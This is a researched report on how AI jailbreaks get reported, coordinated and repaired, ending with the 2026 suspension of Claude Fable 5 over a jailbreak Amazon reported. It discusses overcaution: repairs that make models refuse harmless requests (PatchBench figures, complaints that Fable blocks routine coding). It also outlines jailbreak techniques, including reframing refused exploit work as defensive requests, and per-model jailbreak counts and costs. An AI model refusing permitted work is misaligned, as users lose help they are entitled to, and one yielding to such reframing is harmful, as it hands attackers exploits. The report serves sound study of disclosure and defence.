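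### Disputes over severity and timing

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object most to the developer's control over what happens after someone reports a flaw. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers and has contacts at those developers. Even so, developers dispute how severe its findings are, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't promise to act on any particular report.

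People without such contacts may hear nothing. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried the feedback buttons that Google recommends for problems with its models' answers. The form let them complain about a particular answer but had no place to describe a jailbreak, and Google did not acknowledge their reports.

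They suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of this silence, since a written record of a known risk could help someone sue the developer for negligence. That is possible, but an overworked or badly organised safety team would produce the same silence.

OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports of jailbreaks that help with biological and chemical weapons through bounty programs, whose participants must sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to discuss even repaired jailbreaks without the company's consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that publishing a working jailbreak before it is repaired would be dangerous, but they object that the agreements never expire and do not clearly allow participants to warn other developers whose models have the same flaw. Some capable testers may refuse these terms, which would leave them no safe way to report a weapons-related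 jailbreak.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account is first-hand but covers only a handful of cases, and because they test models for a living, they have an interest in developers taking such findings more seriously. A developer may also have good grounds for a lower rating, such as knowing that its account monitoring would catch anyone who used the jailbreak repeatedly. But it also has a commercial reason to rate flaws as minor, and outsiders can't tell which explanation applies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want developers to publish their rating criteria, as Anthropic has begun to do with its severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, and to let an independent expert hear appeals.

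### Why one flaw needs several reports

A report to one company does little for others whose models share the flaw, because each company controls only its own safeguards. A company that builds an application on someone else's model may be unable to repair the flaw itself, and the application's users may not know whose model it runs on.

The person who finds a flaw usually has to tell everyone who needs to know. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that a conscientious researcher might need to contact a dozen organisations and spend a day or more filling in forms. Posting a jailbreak on social media takes a minute and may reach all the developers, but attackers may see it too.

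A coordinator can notify developers on behalf of the people who find flaws. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two jailbreaks, reported by different people, that between them affected eight companies' chatbots. They could get the chatbots to give instructions on subjects such as drugs, weapons and malware, although CERT/CC rated them as low in severity on their own. CERT/CC published its note on 25 April 2025, 50 days after notifying OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek, 38 days after notifying Meta and 17 days after notifying X.

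The note includes a statement from only one of the seven developers, DeepSeek, which replied after three weeks that it considered the problem a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in the system's architecture. CERT/CC recorded that it had received no statement from the other six. Yet it also wrote in its summary that various companies had replied and changed their services. It didn't name them, so readers can't tell which of the seven developers that received the report fixed anything.

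### Proposals for sharing reports

In 2025 Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed a reporting system for AI modelled on the one for software. Longpre and Appel summarise the plan in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Anyone who found a flaw would fill in a standard report that identifies the system, explains how to reproduce the flaw and names the policy it violates. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, the report would also state how often the bad answer appears. That would help with the complaint that such flaws are hard to reproduce, since a developer could check a claimed rate of, say, 30% even if its first few attempts didn't produce the bad answer.

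Developers would accept reports of safety flaws as well as security flaws, and protect researchers from legal action if they follow the rules. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone affected, decide how long to wait before publication, and handle requests for more time. Developers would therefore have less control over when flaws are made public.

Longpre and colleagues later put some of this plan into practice in a system called FLARE-AI. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the system directs people to the proper authorities, because possessing the evidence may be a crime. The answers determine which further questions appear. There are up to 30 fields, but only six are compulsory.

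When the reporter names the affected models, the software suggests developers, coordinators and databases that should receive the report. The reporter chooses which of them to contact and sends each the same machine-readable report. One possible recipient is CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC specialists would review the report, look for the same weakness in other companies' products and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with all of them.

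When FLARE-AI launched in July 2026, however, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, and Zhu and colleagues were still working on adding the others. Nobody yet knows whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, and it cannot make developers respond.

Sharing a report also creates a risk, because any recipient could leak it. If each company had a 2% chance of leaking it (an invented figure), the risk would be 2% with one recipient and about 22% with twelve. Longpre and colleagues reduce this risk by not storing reports centrally, but the recipients still hold copies. For a mild jailbreak, the risk is probably worth taking, since the alternative is to leave eleven companies uninformed. For a jailbreak that gives reliable help with biological weapons, it might be better to send the other companies a description of the weakness without the working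 prompt.

Some developers already exchange reports privately. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Progress Update* states that members have shared collections of jailbreaks under a voluntary agreement. It gives no figures for how many they shared or how many repairs followed. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, but confidential exchanges would be hard to detect.

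The forum also didn't include three of the seven developers that CERT/CC notified in 2025: DeepSeek, Mistral and X. It plans to try sharing information with other AI companies. Wider sharing matters because someone looking for harmful help can use whichever model is still vulnerable.

### The missing figures

No developer seems to publish how many flaws outsiders report in its models, what share it accepts, or how long repairs take. Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still asking for repair times for each model in August 2026. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, says that outsiders cannot see which reports a bounty accepted or why. Among the companies with policies on AI flaws, 65% make some commitment about how they will respond, typically with a timetable, but the policies don't show whether companies keep these commitments.

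Far better figures exist for ordinary software. Lbath and colleagues calculated that Google's Chrome browser team fixed outsiders' reports in a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023 and 44 days in 2025. AI developers can also keep such records when they report flaws themselves. Anthropic (2026) has a public dashboard that counts the flaws it has reported in other people's software and the repairs it knows of. It could publish a similar count of reports about Claude without revealing how to jailbreak it.

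When developers repair flaws without announcing them, the record becomes even harder to reconstruct. After Guan reported the hijacking flaw to Anthropic in October 2025, the company rated it critical, paid $100 in November and added a warning to its documentation. Anthropic, Google and GitHub published no security advisories and requested no entries in the CVE catalogue. Silence is easier to defend for a hosted chatbot, because the developer can repair the model for everyone and an announcement might mainly help attackers. But people run the affected agents within their own software projects, sometimes in old versions, and The Next Web points out that those users may never learn that they are exposed.

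These gaps limit any comparison between ways of finding flaws. Suppose one route produces 200 reports and developers act on 10% of them, while another produces 100 and developers act on 40%. The second route leads to 40 repairs and the first to only 20. Contest organizers publish the number of reports, but nobody outside the companies knows what share developers act on. Without repair dates, it is also impossible to calculate the exposure window for most reported jailbreaks.

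### Does publication speed up repair?

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues showed that software vendors patch flaws faster once the flaws are public, but they had records with dates for many flaws, and for AI models there are only scattered cases. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability* (2025) describes one case, in which a jailbreak could get ChatGPT to explain how to make weapons or drugs. CERT/CC told OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published 45 days later, on 30 January 2025, describing the flaw as mitigated. But SC Media, citing BleepingComputer, reported that the jailbreak still worked that morning. The approaching publication may have hurried OpenAI into a partial repair, or OpenAI may have been working at its usual pace. Nobody appears to have published later tests that would show when the jailbreak stopped working.

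The jailbreaks that people posted openly in early 2023 worked on GPT-3.5 for at least five months, so publicity alone did not bring a quick repair. Private reporting has also failed, as with Barton-Cooper's email to xAI. Another privately reported method still worked on Anthropic's chatbots after five months, according to the researcher who reported it. Comparing published and unpublished cases would be misleading because researchers often publish after a developer has ignored them, so the published flaws may be the ones that developers were already slow to repair.

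There is somewhat better evidence that public pressure changes how a developer receives reports. After the US government reportedly suspended access to Claude Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks, with much less restrictive terms than its biology bounty. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, warn other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, though Anthropic does not pay for the reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since biological weapons are hardly a smaller risk. Anthropic may also have thought that details of a biological jailbreak would be more dangerous to release.

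A deadline can pressure a developer without immediately giving attackers the details. The Zero Day Initiative gives software vendors 120 days to repair a flaw, and the median repair time has stayed close to that limit, which suggests that many vendors schedule their repairs around it. The bounties that accept the most dangerous jailbreaks set no such limit, and participants cannot impose one by threatening to publish, because they have agreed not to.

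## Can a jailbreak be fixed once it is known?

A deadline helps only if the developer can repair the flaw. Developers can usually repair an ordinary software bug. Heartbleed came from a missing check on the length of a message, and programmers fixed it by adding the check. Anyone could then read the new code and see why the attack no longer worked.

Developers train a model to refuse by showing it many examples of requests to refuse and requests to answer, and training adjusts billions of weights until the model usually responds as they want. A jailbreak is a request that this training failed to cover, so there is no written rule to correct. If the developer trains the model to refuse that request, they have to test whether it also refuses reworded versions and whether it now refuses harmless requests that look similar, because nobody can tell either from reading the weights.

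A jailbreak can be reworded in an enormous number of ways, so the value of a repair depends on how much it blocks beyond the prompt that someone reported. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's comparison of leading models, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. They counted more than 100 million ways to combine them. A developer that blocked a thousand combinations a day would need about 270 years to block them all. But each combination relies on one of 23 core strategies, so a repair that defeated one strategy would block about four million combinations if they were spread evenly across the strategies.

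### Five ways to repair a hosted model

A developer that controls the servers has five main options. The times below are rough, because developers seldom publish the dates of their repairs.

| Repair | Time needed | What it stops | Cost to harmless users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the known wording | Hours | Copies and near-copies | Very low |
| Retrain the model | Often months | The reported prompt and whatever the model learns to treat as similar | Can be high and hard to notice |
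| Update a safety classifier | Days or weeks | Attacks that resemble known ones | Adjustable, but a stricter setting causes more false refusals |
| Train on generated variants | Little more than a classifier update | Many unseen wordings of the same attack | Depends on how closely the variants resemble harmless requests |
| Ban accounts | As soon as a pattern of misuse appears | One person, until they get another account | Affects few people, but they lose all access |

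A developer can block a jailbreak's known wording by adding a text filter, which requires no training. Few innocent people notice the filter, since hardly anyone types a long jailbreak by accident. It stops anyone who can only paste what they found on a forum, but attackers can get around it by rewriting the prompt. Timm and colleagues assumed that developers had already blocked the most widely shared prompts, so they took the ideas from public jailbreaks and wrote new text.

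Retraining the model can block more jailbreaks, because the model may learn to refuse the idea behind a prompt as well as its exact words. But according to *JailbreaksOverTime*, retraining a leading model takes so much time and money that the model's refusals often lag the latest jailbreaks by months or more.

A developer can retrain a safety classifier without changing the model. Anthropic chose this repair when a reported jailbreak took Claude Fable 5 offline in 2026. *JailbreaksOverTime* measured how quickly such a classifier goes out of date. Its dataset combined 3,900 jailbreak prompts with 19,650 ordinary requests, all dated between February and December 2023. A classifier trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later.

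They then let the classifier label each week's new prompts itself and retrained it on those labels. At a setting that blocked one harmless request in a thousand, weekly retraining cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%. People labelled only the first month of data, and the results were as good as when people labelled everything. This worked because jailbreaks in 2023 changed gradually, so the classifier recognised most new ones by their resemblance to older ones.

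Retraining a classifier on its own labels fails when an attack is completely new, because the classifier may label the attack harmless and then learn from that mistake. The researchers therefore built another system that removes the harmful question from a suspicious prompt, substitutes other questions the model should refuse, and checks whether the model answers them. This system missed 4.1% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests, but it caught some machine-generated attacks that the classifier had missed. The researchers thought it was better suited to alerting staff than to retraining classifiers automatically.

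These results probably overstate how well the classifier works, because the researchers assumed that attackers did not know about it and were not trying to get past it. Classifiers have done much worse in other tests of unfamiliar attacks. *Adversarial poetry and the efficacy of AI guardrails*, published by the security vendor F5, describes a study in which the accuracy of one of the strongest public classifiers fell from about 91% on standard tests to 33.8% on attacks that were new to it.

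Even a low rate of false refusals can block many harmless requests. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in a thousand is a jailbreak attempt. A classifier that catches nearly all of these attempts and wrongly blocks one harmless request in a thousand will block about as many harmless requests as jailbreak attempts.

Developers can also train a classifier on attacks that nobody has tried yet. They have a language model write many jailbreaks similar to a reported one and add these to the training data. Peng and colleagues tested five versions of this approach in *Rapid Response* (2024). Given one example of each kind of jailbreak, the best version cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, and of attacks that differed more from the examples by a factor of more than 15.

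This is the best answer to endless rewordings, and it makes each outside report more valuable, since a developer may need only one example to block hundreds of variants. But the difference between 240 and 15 shows that protection weakens as attacks become less like the reported case. A company that receives a description of a weakness but not the working prompt would first have to recreate an example.

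A developer can ban the accounts of people who use jailbreaks, as well as block particular prompts. The developer has many chances to notice someone who searches for a jailbreak by trial and error, because that person sends many suspicious requests, but almost none to notice someone who copies a jailbreak that works the first time. Bans also do little unless the developer checks identities, because a banned user can open another account. The people most at risk of an unfair ban are those whose honest work looks like an attack, including the researchers who ask for a safe harbour.

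### A safety case with daily repairs

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how these repairs might work together. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns a hypothetical developer whose model could help a novice (someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) cause large-scale harm.

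The developer gathers jailbreaks caught by its classifiers, posted online or reported by outsiders for a bounty. It also buys jailbreaks on black markets if they are cheap enough for a novice to afford. It adds all of them to the training data for the model and the classifiers, and updates both every 24 hours. Users who keep sending suspicious requests face suspension, then a warning and a ban, and staff may report the worst cases to the police. Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return.

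The argument allows for some jailbreaks to remain. Red-teamers try to get answers to a set of dangerous requests and record how long it takes. The developer then estimates how many novices would be willing to spend that long and how much harm they would do. Bans would interrupt the testing, so the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds time to their totals. A different team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks, which determines how much time to add.

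Testing continues after release. If jailbreaks become easier to find, the developer must strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the estimated risk crosses a preset limit. Clymer and colleagues allow one month for this, a figure they call an arbitrary placeholder.

The 24-hour schedule is also an assumption, and an optimistic one, since some jailbreaks have kept working for months. If a developer could repair jailbreaks within a day, attackers would have about a day to use each one, even if they learned of it at the same time as defenders. But someone would have to notice each jailbreak, and each day's update would have to work without making the model much less useful.

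### What repairs do to harmless requests

A developer can block a jailbreak by making the model refuse almost everything that resembles it, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-3.5 in November 2023. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) set out to measure the damage such fixes do.

The researchers tested eight openly available models with 15,314 harmful prompts from public collections and looked for responses that gave usable harmful help. After automatic filtering and manual review, they kept 50 cases per model, 400 in total. For each case, another language model wrote 19 harmful variants of the prompt, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings. It also wrote ten harmless requests, five with the same structure as the original and five with the same alarming words. A good repair should make the model refuse the original and its variants but still answer the harmless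 requests.

Canesse and colleagues tested four repair methods on four small models. All four methods use activation steering, which pushes a model towards refusal by changing the numbers passing through it as it runs, without changing its weights. The simplest, AST, pushes equally hard on every request, while AlphaSteer is designed to push only where needed. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of harmful requests refused and the second is the share of similar harmless requests not refused.

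| Model | Before repair | AST | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 40% / 99% | 96% / 67% | 93% / 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 32% / 99% | 90% / 63% | 73% / 96% |
| Llama 8B | 31% / 97% | 88% / 48% | 88% / 74% |
| Gemma 4B | 18% / 99% | 87% / 28% | 66% / 95% |

AlphaSteer came close to a precise repair on Qwen. On the other three models, it either let through more than a quarter of the harmful requests or refused about a quarter of the harmless ones. The most effective method for each model still missed 4% to 12% of the harmful requests.

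General tests can miss this damage. After repair with another method, CAST, Llama's score on a standard exam covering many subjects fell by only 0.07 percentage points, but the share of similar harmless requests it refused rose by 26 points.

The figures do not measure how often a leading hosted model refuses harmless requests after a repair. The models tested were small, and the harmless requests were deliberately close to the harmful ones, so ordinary users would meet far fewer refusals. Developers of hosted models can also use separate classifiers, and one of Anthropic's raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic very little. But people whose work involves dangerous subjects, such as toxicologists, send many requests of the kind that these repairs blocked. Canesse and colleagues also leave open whether the damage builds up when a developer repairs the same model many times.

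Some public comparisons have begun to measure both whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they answer harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced one such index in December, which also tests whether refusals hold up under common attacks.

### Known defences that some developers do not use

Some jailbreaks keep working because a developer has not adopted a defence that its competitors already use. FAR.AI's leaderboard shows how much this matters. Timm and colleagues generated 1,000 jailbreaks by combining building blocks at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more. The researchers screened these on small sets of harmful requests, then tested those that passed on 72 requests in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least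 75% of the requests in one field.

| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among the expert's 500 | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's jailbreaks were universal in at least one field. The expert's jailbreaks did best in the same places as the random ones, which suggests that both exploited the same weaknesses. Fixing those weaknesses could therefore stop many jailbreaks at once. The costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would actually pay.

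Alongside the results, FAR.AI published a minimum standard: no known or easily found version of these attacks should reliably get dangerous help from a model. The recommended defences include filtering requests and answers, and monitoring the model's internal activity and the reasoning it writes before it answers. Developers have described such defences publicly, and some already run them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* concludes that security today depends on choice rather than on the limits of technology.

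Grok's record partly supports this. Ten of the expert's jailbreaks were universal in biology against Grok 4.3, and none were against Grok 4.5. The number of universal jailbreaks in each of the other four fields stayed about the same or rose, so the developer evidently made progress in biology without making it in the rest.

DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in 2026, is a similar case. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak written for the previous model worked on V4-Pro unchanged. DeepSeek could have trained the new model to resist this jailbreak, which anyone could look up. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken V4-Pro to write many of the harmful requests for their own tests.

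Still, "a choice" understates the work involved. Timm and colleagues say the strongest safeguards they tested appear to have taken more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. Their test set also contained no harmless requests, so a model that refused far too much could still score well. The leaderboard therefore shows that better protection is possible, but not how much it hinders ordinary users.

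A model that scores zero may still be breakable. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to a model's responses, which they consider especially effective against well-defended models. They found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6 Sol, when they tested it around the end of June. Earlier in the year, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had developed one in six hours that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. The published results don't show whether FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak because the updates worked or because its attacks were weaker than AISI's.

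Later results suggest that a developer that has fallen behind can catch up quickly. F5 Labs scores models on its own security index. In August 2026, its *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* gave Grok 4.5 the lowest score, 45, compared with 70 for Grok 4.3. Grok 4.7 came third with 93 in a later F5 Labs ranking, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. F5 Labs uses different attacks from FAR.AI, so this improvement does not show that the weaknesses FAR.AI found are gone.

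Google's newer models still have gaps too. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards on chemical weapons requests at 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both tested in November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 12 tries on Gemini and 49 on GPT. But one success may yield only one answer, which is much less useful than a universal jailbreak.

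### Are jailbreaks getting harder to find?

Researchers can read the trend in two ways. Each repair may leave countless variants for attackers to try next, or repairs may accumulate and make each new jailbreak harder to find than the last. If repairs accumulate, skilled attackers should need more time to find a jailbreak in each new model. AISI has measured this time on successive models.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. AISI's experts searched each model for a universal jailbreak that would get answers about biological misuse. The older model took them 10 minutes, because a publicly known technique still worked. The newer one took more than seven hours, about 40 times the effort, and they had to develop a new technique. AISI expected that a novice would need far longer.

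That is good evidence that safeguards can improve quickly, but it compares only two models, and AISI did not name them or their developers. GPT-5.5 took six hours to break the following spring, which was no improvement on seven, though that test concerned cyber attacks, which developers may have spent less time defending against. Hours are also an imperfect measure because the attackers improve. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of AISI's red team, said the team came up with more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress. If the attackers are more skilled than they were a year ago, a model that takes them the same number of hours has become harder to break.

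The gains are also narrow. Davies described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. This helps explain why a company can report strong safeguards while people on social media break the same model on the day of its release. Davies attributed the improvement to investment in safeguards, since more capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak. In AISI's analysis of the 2025 agent contest, differences in general ability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness.

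Several findings support the view that repairs never end. By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. Two months later, it announced an automated attack that could produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This attack may reduce the human effort needed to find a jailbreak, which AISI's earlier figures measured. Grok 4.5's scores show that a developer's new model can be less resistant to jailbreaks than its previous one.

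Repairs might still help if the remaining jailbreaks make the model less capable, as some did in Anthropic's bounties. But Timm and colleagues cite 2026 research in which this loss of capability disappears as models improve, so developers cannot rely on it.

The evidence suggests that repairs accumulate where a developer keeps working on them. High-risk jailbreaks became rarer per attempt across Anthropic's successive bounties, although the numbers were small, and none of 1,500 combinations of familiar techniques broke either of the two strongest models in FAR.AI's test. Outside testing has contributed, with FAR.AI's reports prompting fixes at OpenAI and Google, according to its 2025 update *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Gleave had worked on the problem for a decade and was pessimistic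 about defences until recently. But protection remains modest if a specialist can break a leading model in less than a working day. Davies thought in 2025 that defenders were still "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated attackers.

AISI's hours also measure only the time the first finder needs. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak that took seven hours to find, the next person may need only minutes to use it. Making jailbreaks harder to discover therefore protects people only while the finder keeps the technique private.

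## What happened when one reported jailbreak took Claude Fable 5 offline?

Researchers at Amazon found the best-known jailbreak of 2026 and reported it privately. The US government heard about it within days, and its response left every user of Claude Fable 5 without access to the model for more than two weeks. Officials called the jailbreak a threat to national security, but Anthropic and an outside expert who read Amazon's report thought it was trivial.

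### From release to shutdown

Anthropic says that the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. At first the company gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted partners. In the month before launch, it doubled the staff working on Fable's cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its own teams, the US government, AISI and private firms together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. The company expected people to find narrow ones. To catch anyone who used them, it kept customers' data for 30 days, which many customers disliked.

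Fable became public on Tuesday, 9 June. Pliny soon announced a jailbreak and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. The company said Pliny had overcome the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse. However, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that people had got round the restriction on cyberattacks. The disagreement is partly about what "jailbreak" means. Refusal training is a safeguard, so getting past it is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, but an attacker gains little if the classifiers still stop the dangerous answers.

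Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and was among the first companies to receive Mythos. That week, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable to help with security work that its safeguards should have blocked. In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) reconstructed what followed from interviews with more than half a dozen people. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He told Bessent the same day, adding that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading developer's models.

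On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. At 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received an export-control order from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The order required government approval before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison (2026) ran a script to record when access ended and was cut off at 9:59 pm, less than four days after Fable became public.

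Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

### Where the accounts conflict

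The government and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company had. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic describes a 1 pm call in which the company was given 90 minutes and no details of the threat. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. This report fits the government's version somewhat better, although the requests could have come after the 1 pm call.

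It is also unclear who raised the alarm. Axios reports that at least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, while Herrera and Nolan trace the order to Jassy's conversation with Bessent. Fortune (2026) could not establish whether Amazon tested Fable on its own initiative or at the White House's request. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, partly blamed a bypass that one researcher published. Anthropic and the news outlets instead point to Amazon's report.

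Officials may have had other reasons to act. Herrera and Nolan cite Washington Post reporting that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to the administration's approved list of Mythos users, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The administration and Anthropic were also in a dispute over military use of the company's models. The harshness of the order is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the jailbreak was.

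### What Amazon had found

Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a specialist in handling software flaws who advises the Commerce Department. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her for the review (quoted in Willison, 2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source programs with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused a direct request to look for security problems, but did closely related work when the researchers made an ordinary defensive request. They then turned the output, partly by hand, into scripts for testing repairs.

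Anthropic says Fable identified several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. But Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws. It also found that every model it tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

This is good evidence that the demonstration gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence that the technique couldn't do so in other cases. Tests on easy flaws cannot show whether it would get Fable to find flaws that no other model can, the ability its safeguards are supposed to contain. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, though its published account includes no tests on harder code. The company also says the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable's old and new safeguards and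 agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

Anthropic's own rules give the government's view some support. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits, are routine for professional security testers but also for criminals. Fable is meant to block these too.
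- Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other models can already find. Fable blocks many of them as a safety margin.
- Benign uses include debugging and repairing known flaws, and Fable is meant to allow them.

Most of what Amazon obtained belongs in the last two groups, but the exploit demonstration looks like high-risk use. These uses are hard to separate because a script that checks whether a flaw is gone may have to try to trigger it, so an attacker can start from the same code a defender uses as a test.

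### Fix it or withdraw it

Anthropic had repeatedly said that models of this class were too dangerous for the general public. If that was true, Fable's safeguards were all that kept those abilities from its users, and officials had reason to treat any gap as urgent. An official told Axios that no other company's model had passed the bar set by Mythos, and that the government had to be sure its own defences were ready before models that strong came out. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. Acting before anyone had fully checked the report also makes sense if a false alarm interrupts service for a few weeks while a missed threat could lead to an attack on a bank.

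Anthropic responded that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". AISI's tests support this prediction, since by December 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a universal jailbreak had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, so a ban on any model with a known bypass would have removed that model too.

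Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a transparent process for doing so. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because it relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems. Moussouris objected that the order did not hinder attackers, who could use foreign and open-weight models, while defenders lost a tool for fixing their software.

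According to press accounts during the suspension, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. They lifted the controls after Anthropic met a much easier standard by blocking one technique and promising the government earlier access to future models.

### The repair and its price

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier on the reported behaviour. It blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and Anthropic expects the few answers that get through to be too vague to help an attacker. If Amazon found the flaw between 9 and 11 June, the fix reached users 20 to 22 days later. Outsiders who report ordinary software flaws through the Zero Day Initiative typically wait more than three months for a fix, but few of those flaws get this much attention from a company's leaders and a government.

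The suspension further shortened the time attackers had to use the technique on the public model, to less than four days, because Anthropic could switch the model off for everyone. The dispute also made the technique widely known. Anthropic described it in general terms on the night of the order, and Fortune (2026) had published the wording by 15 June, about two weeks before Fable returned with a fix. This publicity probably did little harm, since Fable was offline and other models did the same work without any bypass. A dangerous jailbreak publicized the same way might have worked on other companies' models, which were still running.

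The repair probably did not make attacks much harder. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws when Anthropic tested them. Unless Opus refuses, the attacker still gets the same help. The repair matters more if someone could have extended the technique to flaws that only Fable can find.

The new classifier flags innocent requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic has not said by how much. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users had already complained that Fable was too restrictive. Anthropic's launch figure, under 5% of sessions affected, is little help in measuring the increase, because an average over all users can hide a large rise among programmers. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would weaken the model for defence,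 and in July published a post entitled "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders".

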